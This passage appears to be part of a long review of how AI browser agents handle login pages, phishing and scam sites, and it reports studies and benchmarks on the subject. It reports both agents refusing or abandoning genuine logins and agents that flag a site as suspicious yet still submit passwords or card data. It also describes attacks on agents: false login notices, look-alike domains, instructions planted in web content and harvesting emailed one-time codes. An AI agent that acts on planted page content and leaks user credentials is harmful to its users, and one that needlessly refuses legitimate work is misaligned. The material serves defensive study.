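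The individual cells are weak evidence on their own. Each value is close to a multiple of one-twelfth, which suggests about twelve runs per agent and version. If so, the main effect is a difference of 14 runs in 60, which is unlikely to be chance. The drop for a different course is only four runs, so it could be chance, and the rise when the page called the steps optional is just as uncertain.

The 55.0% in the control version is arguably the more worrying result, because the agents met the extra demand more than half the time without any persuasion. Wu, Chen and colleagues similarly found that on deceptive pages, the text-based version of Browser Use took the unsafe action in 41.27% of cases without added persuasive text and 36.30% with it. They suggest that obvious manipulation sometimes triggers a model's safety training, whereas a bare credit card field in a course form contains nothing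 suspicious. These results fit the tendency of phone-use agents to fill in optional fields, and they mean that removing manipulative text from pages wouldn't eliminate the problem.

AgentBait also worked on more realistic pages. Wu, Hong and colleagues cloned pages from 26 real websites and added a pop-up at the point where the agent would have finished its task. The attack's success rate fell by 12.4%, mostly because the agents struggled with the more complicated pages. Among runs where the attack succeeded or the agent explicitly refused, the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time.

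*WAAA! Web Adversaries Against Agentic Browsers* argues that earlier security research on agentic browsers focused on prompt injection and overlooked older web attacks designed to trick people. It describes the agent as a confused deputy that can't distinguish the steps of its task from such attacks. The paper lists 20 attacks, implements 18, and reproduces 14 on four major models to test whether they generalize. Ten traditional web threats reappeared, often stronger, once untrusted page content could influence the agent.

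A false sign-in notice can lead an agent to log in without looking like an injected command. It can be visible, polite and identical to a truthful notice on another site, so a filter that searches pages for hidden text or attempts to override the user's instructions would find nothing.

### Warnings in the agent's prompt

Agent-E's built-in prompt includes a caution against login requests, but AgentBait still succeeded against it in 70.6% of cases, the second-highest rate among the five agents. The rate was highest for LiteWebAgent, which is instructed to keep its actions within the current task. AgentBait succeeded only slightly less often, in 65.6% of cases, against SeeAct, which is instructed to stop when an action would be harmful. Wu, Hong and colleagues conclude that models can't reliably use an abstract warning to judge a particular page, and they built Supervisor, a module that checks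 actions before the agent carries them out.

However, none of AgentBait's four goals was specifically a login. The result shows that Agent-E's caution didn't make it wary of deception in general, but not how it would have responded to a false login notice.

Agent-E also did much better in *Harness Matters*, where attacks against it succeeded in 20.24% of usable runs, the lowest rate of the six open-source set-ups. It was still the most resistant when all six used GPT-4o. It isn't clear why the two studies disagree so sharply, especially since the second adapted some of its pages from the first. Wu, Chen and colleagues link much of Agent-E's resistance to the way it extracts only the content relevant to the task before the model reasons about the page.

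They also removed cautions from the prompts of Agent-E and Browser Use, including one against unnecessary logins. Both agents then stopped fewer attacks at the planning stage, and Agent-E's rate fell from 92.86% to 69.77%. But the attacks in this test were harmful requests from the user, not deceptive pages, so the results don't show whether a caution about logins helps against such pages.

Another of their tests helps explain why a false login is hard to remove once it has entered the plan. In Agent-E, one model can summarise a page's demand into a plan, which another model then treats as a trusted instruction. When the researchers also gave the planning model the user's original request, it stopped 43.59% of attacks, up from 19.35%. In the returns errand, the model could then compare "sign in to the shop" with "how long do I have to return something?", which makes the mismatch easier to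 see.

In *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026) tested warnings on four models: GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. They gave each agent a user profile that included a password, a payment card and a social security number, then sent the agent to 91 fake websites. When the agents had no guidance, the most sensitive data reached the attacker in 72.7% of sessions, ranging from 54.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 93.1% for Gemini 3 Flash.

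A phishing checklist lowered the rate to 19.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only from 82.3% to 81.4% for Llama 4 Scout. The strictest prompt, which told the agent to pause before every submission and ask itself whether the site was safe, lowered the overall rate to 49.4%.

Even with that prompt, agents that had said a site looked suspicious still submitted the data in 35.9% of sessions. Some wrote that they had done their checks and could proceed, and others wrote that the form was labeled as secure.

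Roy and colleagues also ran the agents on ten benign sites that asked for the same information for legitimate reasons, and report no leakage there. But they define leakage as sensitive data reaching an attacker, and a benign site has no attacker, so the zero may follow from the definition and may not supply the comparison that LoginTrap lacks. It also doesn't establish whether the warnings stopped agents from completing forms that their users needed completed.

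## Checking that the login page belongs to the right service

An agent can judge correctly that a task needs a login and still send the password to a thief. In the shoe-order errand, for example, it might follow a link in a fake delivery email to a form the sender controls. Search results carry the same risk. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how agents behave on fraudulent websites, documents a sponsored Google result that led to a fake supermarket store. Browser warnings catch only some of these sites. The same paper cites earlier research in which Google Safe Browsing flagged fewer than one in five phishing sites, with an average delay of 4.5 days.

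To check that a login page belongs to the service that issued the credentials, an agent compares the page's origin with a trusted record of where that service accepts them. The record might be the address saved with the password, a bookmark, or a list from the user's employer. It can't come from the page itself or from the message that linked to the page. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026), a study of agents that screen email, includes 73 phishing emails in which the attacker used one registered domain for both the sender's address and the link. A check that only compared the sender's domain with the link's would pass all of them.

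### A look-alike address

*1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed* (Meller, 2026) describes a test in which a user asks an agent to open a document that a colleague has shared. The link in the email leads to a Microsoft 365 login form at acmecorp-sharepoint.com-docs.cloud. Suppose the saved record contains https://login.microsoftonline.com, where Microsoft normally accepts these passwords. The check then has four steps.

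1. Take the address from the browser. The attacker controls the logo, the page title and the text of the link.
2. Compare the schemes. If both are https, that rules out very little, because an attacker can use https too.
3. Compare the host names, starting from the right. The last part, "cloud", is the top-level domain, and com-docs.cloud is the registrable domain, the part that somebody registers. Its owner can put any words in front of it, including "acmecorp-sharepoint". The ".com" in the middle only looks like an ending.
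4. Decide. The record's registrable domain is microsoftonline.com and the page's is com-docs.cloud, so the agent withholds the password.

A program can skip the third step and test whether the two host names are identical. Reading a host name from the right helps people and language models because they may otherwise stop at the first familiar word.

In 1Password's test of eight models, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall score, but it submitted the password and only then explained that the address was fake. Meller reports that the models averaged 13% on this scenario without guidance. Every model scored 100% after receiving a 1,200-word guide that included a rule to read the domain from the right before opening a link. 1Password, which sells a password manager, wrote both the test and the guide. The article doesn't report whether the guide made models refuse genuine logins.

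Comparing the form with the company's SharePoint address would have been a check against the wrong record. The agent would have rejected Microsoft's real login page as well, because the two have different domains. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* warns of a similar problem with email filters. In its main benchmark, 98.4% of legitimate emails linked to the sender's own domain, so rules based on matching domains produced few false alarms, but they produced many more on legitimate emails that linked elsewhere.

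It is also safer to have ordinary software compare the login page's domain with the official one than to have a model judge whether they match. *ClaimMirage* (Chiba, Nakano and Koide, 2026) asked five models whether misspelled versions of brand names deserved a security alert. When the prompt included the brand's official domain, Llama 3.3 70B's alert rate was still 45.3 percentage points lower if the name contained a reassuring phrase such as "not-phishing" than if it contained neutral words of the same length. Two of the other models hardly changed their answers. The models were fairly small and weren't operating browsers, but an exact string comparison would find a mismatch whatever words the attacker added.

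### What CredLeakBench tested

*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tests the destination check directly and measures both leaks and false refusals. It uses 15 invented services, from banks to family apps, each with an official domain. The only authorised destination for a user's details for a service is that service's official host name over a valid https connection. An agent leaks if it submits the details anywhere else.

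The deceptive pages used eight kinds of clue:

- a misspelling, such as meridian-reenue.example for meridian-revenue.example;
- the wrong ending, such as kestrel-credit.invalid for kestrel-credit.example;
- a character that resembles the correct one;
- the service's name in front of an unrelated domain, such as orchard-market.example.sso-gateway.test;
- a numerical IP address in place of a name;
- a page with one service's branding on another host;
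- the correct host over unencrypted http;
- a certificate warning before the login form.

In 512 scenarios, the user gave the agent an address and asked it to sign in to a named service. In another 256, the agent had a set of account details, but its only task was to sort an inbox containing one message about an account. Half of the scenarios in each group were genuine. The researchers recorded what the agents submitted and ignored what they claimed to have done. They counted a genuine scenario as a false refusal if the agent never submitted a form, whether or not it explained why.

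| Model | Login requested: leak | Login requested: false refusal | Inbox only: leak | Inbox only: false refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% |
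| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.7% | 12.8% | 41.4% | 45.3% |

(Three of the Llama figures are averages of the rates that the paper gives for separate conditions.)

When the user asked for a login, the agents usually logged in on genuine pages but often did so on fake ones too. Many assumed a page was safe because the user had supplied the link. After submitting a password, agents also filled in a follow-up page that asked for identity and financial details, which could lead to further losses.

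In the inbox scenarios, every model leaked less but left far more genuine cases unfinished. Calling these cases "false refusals" is debatable, because nobody had asked the agent to sign in to anything, and an agent that applied the necessity test might reasonably sort the messages and leave the accounts alone. Claude Opus 4.8's false refusal rate of 88.3% could therefore reflect restraint as much as a failure to recognise genuine pages. The leaks are harder to excuse, since an email alone was enough to cause them.

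### Why a trusted domain reduced both errors

The averages above combine conditions with very different results. In half of the scenarios with a requested login, the agent either received the official domain and was told to compare it, or had a tool that made the comparison. In the other half, it had no guidance or only general advice to act safely. Each cell below gives the leak rate, then the false refusal rate.

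| Model | No guidance | General advice | Official domain and instruction | URL-checking tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31.2% / 25.5% | 23.4% / 24.0% | 12.5% / 1.0% | 12.5% / 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.9% / 18.8% | 53.6% / 7.8% | 12.0% / 0.0% | 12.5% / 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 64.1% / 0.0% | 59.4% / 0.0% | 25.0% / 0.5% | 14.1% / 0.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 71.9% / 25.0% | 70.3% / 21.9% | 22.4% / 1.6% | 18.8% / 1.6% |
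| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.3% / 14.1% | 75.5% / 14.1% | 20.3% / 7.8% | 20.3% / 1.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.5% / 3.1% | 85.9% / 3.1% | 54.7% / 0.0% | 39.1% / 4.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% / 5.2% | 88.5% / 6.8% | 71.9% / 15.6% | 62.5% / 23.4% |

When given the official domain and the instruction, five of the seven models had fewer leaks and fewer false refusals. Gemini 3.6 Flash went from no false refusals to what appears to be one. Only Llama-3.1-8B had a clear rise in false refusals, along with a modest fall in leaks.

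Security measures usually make an agent more suspicious, so it refuses more genuine login pages along with more fake ones. A record of the service's trusted domain instead gives the agent information it lacked. The services were fictional, so no model could have learned in training whether kestrel-credit's domain ended in ".example" or ".invalid". With the record, the agent has a reason to stop when the page's domain doesn't match and a reason to continue when it does.

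The results when the user urged caution support this explanation. In a quarter of the scenarios, the user asked the agent to confirm that the address was genuine before logging in. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 51.6% of the genuine logins in these scenarios, compared with 1.0% after a neutral request. The paper's breakdowns together show that nearly all of those refusals came when the agent did not have the official domain. In that situation, Claude Sonnet 5 must have refused at least 89 of 96 genuine logins. This was arguably what the user had asked for, since the agent had nothing to check the address against.

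The experiment doesn't show how much the domain and the instruction to use it each helped, because the agents received both together. Each invented service had only one correct host, so the experiment also doesn't show how well exact matching works for a service like Microsoft's, which takes passwords on a different domain from the one the user set out to visit.

### The missing part of the comparison

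Agents missed unencrypted http more often than any other clue. In the requested-login scenarios, each of the seven models leaked in 81% to 94% of the http cases. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked in 90.6% of them but in only 9.4% of the cases with a misspelled domain. The instruction told agents to compare the page's domain with the official one, and an http page on the official host passes that test. Comparing full origins, including the scheme, would have caught the problem.

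This gap may account for almost all of the better models' remaining leaks. Http pages made up 12.5% of the deceptive cases, and with either form of help, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 leaked the password in 12.0% to 12.5% of cases. These figures suggest that the two models withheld the password on nearly every page with the wrong host name, but this is an inference because the paper doesn't break down each condition by clue.

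Unlike the other clues, http can appear on a genuine page, and the risk comes from someone on the network. The headline leak rates are therefore somewhat too high for readers who care only about fake sites. Without the http cases, Claude Sonnet 5's rate would fall from 19.9% to about 10%, and Claude Opus 4.8's from 31.2% to about 23%.

### Finding the genuine site instead

An agent that rejects a fake link protects the password, but the user may still have a bill to pay. Ahmed and colleagues built another 1,024 scenarios to test whether agents would then reach the real service by themselves. In the main group, a phishing email concerned a task that the user really needed to do. The correct address was available either as a full login URL in the agent's account records or as a domain in an older, genuine email. They counted a recovery when the agent sent the correct password to the real site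 and no details to the fake one. There were 672 cases left after they excluded those in which the simulator offered no separate route to the real site.

| Model | Recovered | Leaked | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 27.7% | 10.4% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.5% | 29.2% | 57.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 13.1% | 7.3% | 79.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% | 42.6% | 49.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6.3% | 0.0% | 93.8% |
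| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.7% | 19.8% | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The agents rarely recovered, mainly because they seldom tried. Across the 768 scenarios in the main group, no model made more than 12 failed attempts to log in at the trusted address. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged the problem in 722 scenarios and ignored the message in the other 46. Gemini 3.6 Flash ignored the message in 559.

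Some of this was a general reluctance to sign in from an inbox, which would make an agent unlikely to look for a replacement link. Even when the email was genuine and its link worked, the models left between 33.9% and 91.7% of cases unfinished.

The user's wording also mattered. GPT-5 mini recovered in 54.2% of cases when the user stressed urgency, 25.0% when the request was neutral and none when it was cautious. Some cautious users may have wanted the agent to ask first, so stopping was not necessarily a mistake. Reporting a suspicious email and leaving the bill to the user is useful, but the benchmark counts it the same as ignoring the bill.

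GPT-5 mini also had trouble finding the address. It recovered in 38.1% of cases when its records contained the full URL, but in 17.3% when it had to find the domain in an old email and work out where to go. The conditions differ in both where the address was and how complete it was, so it's unclear from this comparison which mattered more.

Some models recovered more often when explicitly told to enter details only on the official domain, and to go there themselves if a message called for action on an account. With these instructions, Gemini 3.6 Flash's recovery rate rose from 2.2% to 34.4%. Recovery also rose for GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, but fell for GPT-5 mini, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Reaching the real site didn't guarantee safety. Qwen3.5-9B sent details to the fake site before logging in at the real one in 23 runs, and afterwards in 12.

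### Scam sites in general

The deceptive pages in CredLeakBench all involved a named service with an official address, but many scams don't. For example, a shop that takes payment and never delivers may operate under its own name at its own domain, so checking the destination would not reveal the scam.

Wu, Liu and colleagues studied this wider range of fraud by rebuilding 363 scam websites in 26 languages from sites that victims, watchdogs and authorities had reported. They also built 53 legitimate sites in the same way. Each scam site shows a warning sign, such as a rental deposit that doesn't count towards the rent, before the agent takes the last harmful step. They had to add that sign to about half of the scam sites because many real scams become obvious only after payment.

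Across six models, agents completed 94% to 100% of the tasks on legitimate sites and took the harmful step in 11% (GPT-5.6 Luna) to 35% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) of the tasks on scam sites. They took that step in 28% of cases that involved a payment, but in only 2% of those that involved credentials, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. Sorting the sites by method of fraud instead gives a rate of 7% for credential phishing.

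The agents relied little on the URL. Only 3.2% of the replies that identified a scam cited the URL alone, and hiding it from three of the models hardly changed the results. Two models were allowed to consult other websites, but neither did in 100 runs. So the agents mostly judged the contents of the page, which is a poor way to spot a good copy of a real login form.

A one-sentence warning that some sites may be scams cut deception by 24 percentage points across three models and lowered completion on legitimate sites by only 3 points. The evidence on the page may explain why this warning worked better than the general advice in CredLeakBench, which had a weak effect. A warning can prompt an agent to take a strange deposit seriously, but it doesn't give the agent a way to identify which of two similar addresses is correct.

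### Suspicion that doesn't stop the agent

In 220 of the 492 runs where a scam succeeded (45%), the agent had mentioned a risk specific to the site before it took the harmful step. But agents usually didn't go ahead after raising a concern. They went ahead in 328 of 1,433 payment cases (about 23%) and in only 3 of 360 cases involving credentials, card details or wallet access.

The agents' explanations suggest why payments were different. Of the 354 deceived agents that expressed a concern, 317 cited the user's request as their reason for continuing. Some treated a spending limit as approval for any fee below it. These stated reasons may not be the real causes.

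Wu, Liu and colleagues also asked the agents directly whether each site was a scam, instead of giving them a task. The agents identified 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of those that had deceived them during a task. The different instructions may have led the agents to look for different things, so the result doesn't prove that they knew of the danger when they were deceived.

Disclosure after voiced suspicion was much more common in the Scammer4U benchmark, described in *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*. The paper's abstract reports disclosure in 35.9% of sessions where agents called the site suspicious, the rate mentioned earlier, and in 66.1% of sessions where they voiced no suspicion. Voiced suspicion is therefore a useful signal, but a safeguard that waits for it would miss many of the losses.

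Roy and colleagues decided before the experiment that if no more than 10% of the suspicious sessions ended in disclosure, they would abandon the claim that recognising an attack doesn't reliably prevent it. They also compared matched pairs of sites that differed in one feature. Neither urgent wording nor the choice between a form and a chat made a statistically clear difference. They recommend intercepting the submission at a point that the agent's reasoning doesn't control.

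### How 2% and 86% can both be right

ScamWorld and LoginTrap measured different situations, so ScamWorld's 2% doesn't necessarily contradict the 86% disclosure rate in LoginTrap, where a false notice made signing in look necessary.

| Study | Task | Page | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoginTrap | Ordinary searches and comparisons | Copy of a real page with a false login notice | Typing sensitive details into the login form | 86% |
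| CredLeakBench, login requested, no guidance | Sign in at an address the user gave | Login page with a wrong or insecure address | Submitting any account detail | 31.2% to 86.5% |
| Scammer4U, no guidance | Errands on attacker-controlled sites | Purpose-built fake site | Highly sensitive data reaching the attacker | 72.7% |
| ScamWorld, credential, card and wallet requests | Errands on scam sites | Rebuilt scam with a visible warning sign | Completing the harmful step | 2% |

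Newer models probably account for some of the difference between the LoginTrap and ScamWorld results, since ScamWorld used none of the four older models in LoginTrap. No study has compared the same model in both, so this contribution is untested. Results can also differ widely between benchmarks with the same model. GPT-5.6 Luna leaked credentials in 83.3% of the requested logins in CredLeakBench without guidance, but was deceived in only 6% of the credential-phishing cases in ScamWorld.

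The contents of the pages seem a better explanation. Most of the deceptive pages in CredLeakBench differed from the genuine ones only in their address, and LoginTrap copied real pages and added one notice. ScamWorld's pages were designed to contain evidence of fraud. If agents mainly judge what a page contains, they should do well on ScamWorld and badly on the other two, as they did. This explanation is also untested, because none of the studies added the same warning sign to otherwise identical login pages.

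Another difference is that Guo and colleagues selected notices likely to work on language models, whereas ScamWorld reproduced scams that criminals had aimed at people. Nobody tried the selected notices on ScamWorld's agents, so the effect of this selection is unknown.

The tasks may also have contributed. In LoginTrap, the login looked like a minor step before an ordinary task, while in ScamWorld, handing over a secret was often the last step of the task. Agents may examine a last step more carefully, but this is speculation because neither experiment varied the position of the request.

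The scoring differed too. LoginTrap counted details as soon as the agent typed them into the attacker's form, while ScamWorld required the agent to complete the action. LoginTrap's 86% may include forms that the agent filled in but never submitted, though a malicious page can capture text as it is typed. Guo and colleagues don't report filled-in and submitted forms separately. ScamWorld's 2% also combines passwords with card numbers and wallet access, and an agent may find a request for a wallet's recovery phrase more suspicious than an ordinary login form.

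Having a secret in its context does not fully explain why an agent submits it. Every agent in LoginTrap had sensitive details in its context. Some agents in ScamWorld also had a password, code or recovery phrase, included in the user's instruction, but never submitted it.

The high rates are probably the better guide to phishing pages that closely copy a real service, because the address is almost the only sign of fraud an agent could notice there. The 2% rate applies to sites whose contents reveal the fraud, and an attacker who wants passwords has good reason to avoid building such a site.

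## Ways of giving an agent access to an account

An agent fooled by a fake login page can give away only what it can access, so the damage depends partly on how the user gave it access to the account.

| Arrangement | What the model sees | What a fake login page can get | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password in the prompt | The password | The password | The password, in the agent's history and on the model provider's servers; the session |
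| Placeholder that software replaces on approved sites | A stand-in name | The stand-in name | The password, while it is in the form; the session |
| Separate credential-handling agent | Nothing, for the browsing model; the password, for the second model if it holds it | The password, if the page deceives the second agent too | Messages between the agents; the session |
| Vault fill by a password manager | The account name and whether the login worked | No password, because the address doesn't match | The session |
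| Session inherited from the user's browser | Pages as the signed-in user sees them | No password, unless the model has it from elsewhere | Every account signed in to that browser |
| Separate or signed-out browser profile | Public pages | Nothing from the user's main browser | Any account the agent signs in to later |

Some of these arrangements can be combined. For example, a password manager can fill in logins in a separate profile, which exposes less than either measure alone.

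### A password in the prompt

In the simplest arrangement, the user pastes the password into the request. This needs no extra software and works on any site that accepts a password. But then only the agent's judgement keeps the password off a fake page, so the leak rates in CredLeakBench apply directly.

A password pasted into the chat is also sent to places other than the login form. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, divides an agentic browser into four trust zones: the chat context, third-party servers, the sites the user visits, and the wider internet. The pasted password enters the chat context and, if another company hosts the model, also goes to that company's servers, where the user no longer controls it.

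A password pasted into the chat may stay there. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, a University of Washington study of seven agentic browsers, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) found that all except Claude for Chrome saved the user's chat history. Deleting the chat might not remove every copy, so a user who has pasted a password should probably change it after the task is done.

### Placeholders

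A placeholder lets the model refer to a password without seeing it. Browser Use, the open-source agent from the LoginTrap tests, has a placeholder feature for sensitive data. Flavio Copes' *How AI agents can log in without seeing your passwords* compares this feature with products from the password managers 1Password and Bitwarden.

The developer gives the software a password, a stand-in name for it such as "shop_password", and a list of sites where the password may go. The model sees only the name. To fill in a password field, the model types the name, and the software checks the site's address against the list and substitutes the real password if the site is approved. An attacker's look-alike site therefore gets only the text "shop_password", even if it fools the model.

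The protection depends on which sites the developer approves. Approving every address under a shared hosting domain also approves sites that strangers control. If the developer supplies no list of approved sites, the placeholder still hides the password from the model, but the software may type it into an attacker's form.

Once the software has typed the real password into the page, the agent may read it there on its next look. Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked agents what the user had typed into a password field that showed only dots on the screen. ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome both answered with the hidden text. They didn't test Browser Use, so this isn't evidence that its placeholders leak. But because masking a field on the screen doesn't necessarily hide its contents from an agent, a placeholder system also has to keep the filled-in value out of what the agent reads next.

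### A second agent for credentials

A developer can also give the password to a second agent that only signs in, so the browsing agent, which reads reviews and advertisements, never has it. But the second agent is still a language model, and it has less information about the task than the first.

In *From Monoliths to Swarms*, Malla and Siby (2026) compared single web agents with teams of agents, keeping the model, tools and browser the same. They argue that a team has more difficulty judging whether credentials belong on a domain because each agent has only part of the context. One agent may know what the user asked for while another sees the address. Agents may also trust a message more when it comes from a teammate than from a web page, and a false notice that a login is required could reach the agent that handles credentials as a teammate's request.

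Their experiments included a credential-phishing attack on agents with access to the passwords saved in a Chrome profile. Resistance depended mostly on the model, but for each of the three attacks, the team of agents did much worse than the single agent in at least one combination of model and conditions. Security instructions in the prompt also helped single agents more than teams overall.

Those teams had no agent dedicated to guarding passwords under strict rules, so the results don't rule out the design. A credential agent could be quite safe if software let it fill in a password only at the saved address. But the software would then be providing the protection, and it isn't obvious what the second model would add.

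### One vault fill, step by step

In a vault fill, a password manager enters the credential into the page without showing it to the model. 1Password (2026) announced a platform for this, 1Password for Agents, on 22 October 2026. An early version, described in 1Password's *Closing the credential risk gap for browser use AI agents* (2025), worked through the browser-hosting company Browserbase, and an integration with Claude followed in July 2026.

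According to the October announcement, the agent identifies itself with a digital key, the user sees which credential it is requesting and why, and 1Password fills in the form if the user approves. The company's security documentation for the Claude integration has more detail. In 1Password's example, a user asks Claude to sign in to Amazon and check the status of the latest order.

The user must first pair 1Password's desktop app with Anthropic's Claude app. According to 1Password, its app uses the operating system's code-signing checks to confirm that the program asking for access is the genuine Claude app, and the user then confirms the pairing. After that, a login has seven steps.

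1. **Request.** Claude reaches the login form and asks 1Password for a login, naming the site. It can add a short reason. The request carries cryptographic proof that it comes from a registered agent session.
2. **Search.** 1Password looks for saved logins that match the named site. It treats everything in the request as an unverified claim and displays it as plain text, so a request can't imitate 1Password's own windows.
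3. **Approval.** The desktop app shows the user the login that Claude wants. The user can accept it, choose another or refuse. Anthropic adds that the user confirms the choice with biometrics, such as a fingerprint.
4. **Delivery.** The app sends the approved login through an encrypted channel to 1Password's browser extension. The extension keeps it in memory for that agent session only, and for nine hours at most.
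5. **Origin match.** The extension compares the page with the websites saved with the login. If they don't match, it doesn't fill in the form.
6. **Entry.** Claude stops reading the page. The extension fills in the form, submits it and verifies that the submission happened. If the submission fails, the extension clears the fields before Claude looks again.
7. **Result.** Claude learns whether the login succeeded and goes on to the order history.

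The pause in the sixth step keeps the agent from seeing the form while it contains a password, which placeholders don't always do.

The address match in the fifth step protects the user even if both the agent and the user make a mistake. Suppose the agent reaches the fake Microsoft form at acmecorp-sharepoint.com-docs.cloud and asks for the user's Microsoft login. The request looks reasonable, so the user approves it. The extension still withholds the password, because the page's address isn't among those saved with the login. This check wouldn't protect a user who typed the password by hand.

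1Password says only that it matches the page against the saved websites, so it is unclear whether an unencrypted http page on the correct host would pass. Agents missed this case most often in CredLeakBench.

Claude does learn each approved login's title, username or email address, and saved websites. Engadget's *1Password will let you hand your data security over* reports that agents never receive the username. That conflicts with the documentation for Claude, although the newer integrations may work differently.

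### What vault fill leaves unprotected

A matching address doesn't mean the task needed a login. If the agent tries to sign in because of a notice planted on a genuine shop's page, the address will match and the fill will work. The user can refuse, but the agent supplies the reason shown on the approval screen and may repeat the notice.

The website also receives the password, and any script running on the page can read it when it is entered. Conventional password managers have long had the same weakness. 1Password submits the form immediately to give scripts less time to read the password, and it lists the remaining risk among those it accepts.

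The documented protections also depend on where the browser runs. With Claude, the credentials stay on the user's Mac until the extension submits them to the website. Some of 1Password's other partners, including Browserbase, run the browser on a remote machine, so the password has to reach that machine before it can be entered into a form. The model may still never receive the password, but the user has to trust the remote machine as well.

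Availability is also limited. The Claude integration is a macOS beta that fills in usernames, passwords and one-time codes, but it may not work with buttons such as "Sign in with Google". Reports differ on which agents the October platform already supports. TechRadar's *1Password will now let AI agents log in to accounts for you* describes a rollout that starts with Meta's Muse and Grok Bot, with ChatGPT and Claude Duet to follow, while Engadget describes all four as working already. TechRadar's version seems more likely, because 1Password was still inviting users to join a waitlist, and an Anthropic executive quoted in the launch announcement said the Claude Duet integration would come "soon".

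1Password sells the product, and its partners supplied the endorsements in the announcement. The design is sensible as described, but the description comes from 1Password itself.

### Passkeys

Unlike vault fill, a passkey leaves no password to steal. The service stores a public key, and the user keeps the matching private key. To sign the user in, the service sends a fresh random challenge, the user's device signs it with the private key, and the service checks the signature against the public key.

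The browser offers a passkey only to pages on the domain that registered it, over a secure connection, and includes the page's origin in the data that the device signs. On com-docs.cloud, the browser would find no passkey for Microsoft, even if the agent was convinced that the page was genuine. Because this check is part of the login, neither the agent nor the user can skip it by accident.

Passkeys leave several other routes open:

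- Many services let users sign in with a password instead. A fake page can then ignore the passkey and ask for the password.
- A fake page can still ask for identity or financial details, as the follow-up pages in CredLeakBench did.
- An unnecessary login at a genuine site works normally, because the domain is correct.
- The session afterwards is the same as one that began with a password, so an instruction planted in a customer review can misuse it in the same way.

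Passkeys are also awkward for agents because a device usually requires a fingerprint, face scan or PIN before it signs a challenge. The Claude integration doesn't support them, and Flavio Copes lists them among the things that still block agents. For now, if a site requires a passkey, a takeover is usually needed, in which the agent stops and the user signs in.

### One-time codes and the inbox

Many services ask for a one-time code after the password. The code is supposed to show that the person signing in also has something else, such as the user's phone or access to the user's email. It expires quickly, so a thief who records it can't use it the next day.

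A one-time code gives less protection against a fake page that relays logins in real time. As soon as the agent enters the password and code, the page's owner can use them on the real site. This works because the code, unlike a passkey, isn't tied to the real site's address.

An agent that can also read the user's email can supply both the password and the emailed code, which removes most of the remaining protection. To the service this still looks like two separate proofs of identity, but an attacker has to mislead only one agent. Researchers from the security company Zenity demonstrated the problem in August 2026. SC Media reports that they made the Claude browser extension log in to accounts with multi-factor authentication by having it wait for the emailed codes.

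An agent with access to the user's inbox may be able to get into an account even if nobody gave it the password, because services commonly send password-reset links by email.

Users can restore the separation by having codes sent to a phone the agent can't read, or by using an authenticator app on that phone. 1Password stores some codes alongside the passwords and fills in both after one approval. Anyone who breaks into the vault could then get both, but neither reaches the model, and a password stolen elsewhere is still not enough to sign in. For an agent, this seems better than leaving the codes in an open inbox.

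### The session after the login

Vault fill and passkeys both protect the credential, but neither limits what the agent can do after it signs in. 1Password acknowledges this in its list of accepted risks, which makes the agent's developer responsible for what the agent does during the session. The company's product chief said at the October launch that an agent should do its job "without getting permanent access to everything behind the account". Vault fill prevents the agent from keeping the password, but while the session lasts, the agent, or anyone who misleads it, can use the whole account.

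The agents in Hossen's experiment started in a browser that was already signed in and never handled a password, so hiding the password better would not have prevented the unauthorised actions.

How many accounts an attacker can misuse this way depends on the browser. Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Web*, distinguish three types of web agent:

- **Extensions in the user's own browser.** The agent inherits the open tabs and every signed-in session, and in some cases it can also read files on the computer.
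- **Clean browsers on the user's computer.** The agent starts without cookies or saved passwords, but it can sign in during a task. It can still reach local files.
- **Remote browsers.** The agent starts without access to the user's accounts or files. Some services, such as OpenAI's Operator, let the user sign in there and keep the session for later tasks.

Attacks that planted instructions in ordinary web content, such as comments and advertisements, had reported success rates of 80% to 100% across four agents and nine kinds of harm. Some of the attacks depended on access the browser already had. One, which applied only to agents running as extensions, switched on the user's camera or microphone through a site that the user had previously allowed to use them.

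Kim and colleagues rank agents by whether they can reach no sensitive data, a predefined set of it, or any of it. A signed-out profile is roughly the lowest level, a profile signed in to one shop is the middle, and the user's everyday browser is the highest. If that browser is signed in to 15 accounts and the errand needs one, an agent that inherits its session can reach 14 accounts it doesn't need.

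An agent with a separate profile has to sign in more often, so the user has more requests to approve and false login pages have more chances to succeed. If an agent in the user's own browser is normally signed in to a shop, an unexpected login form there is a reason for suspicion, although genuine sessions expire too. The separate profile still seems safer when the agent never handles the password, because a mistake at a login form then does little harm, while a mistake in a browser full of open accounts may do a lot.

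A separate profile also protects the user less over time if it keeps its sessions. After a month of tasks, a remote browser that stays signed in to every account it has used will have much the same access as the user's own browser.

### What seven agentic browsers could reach

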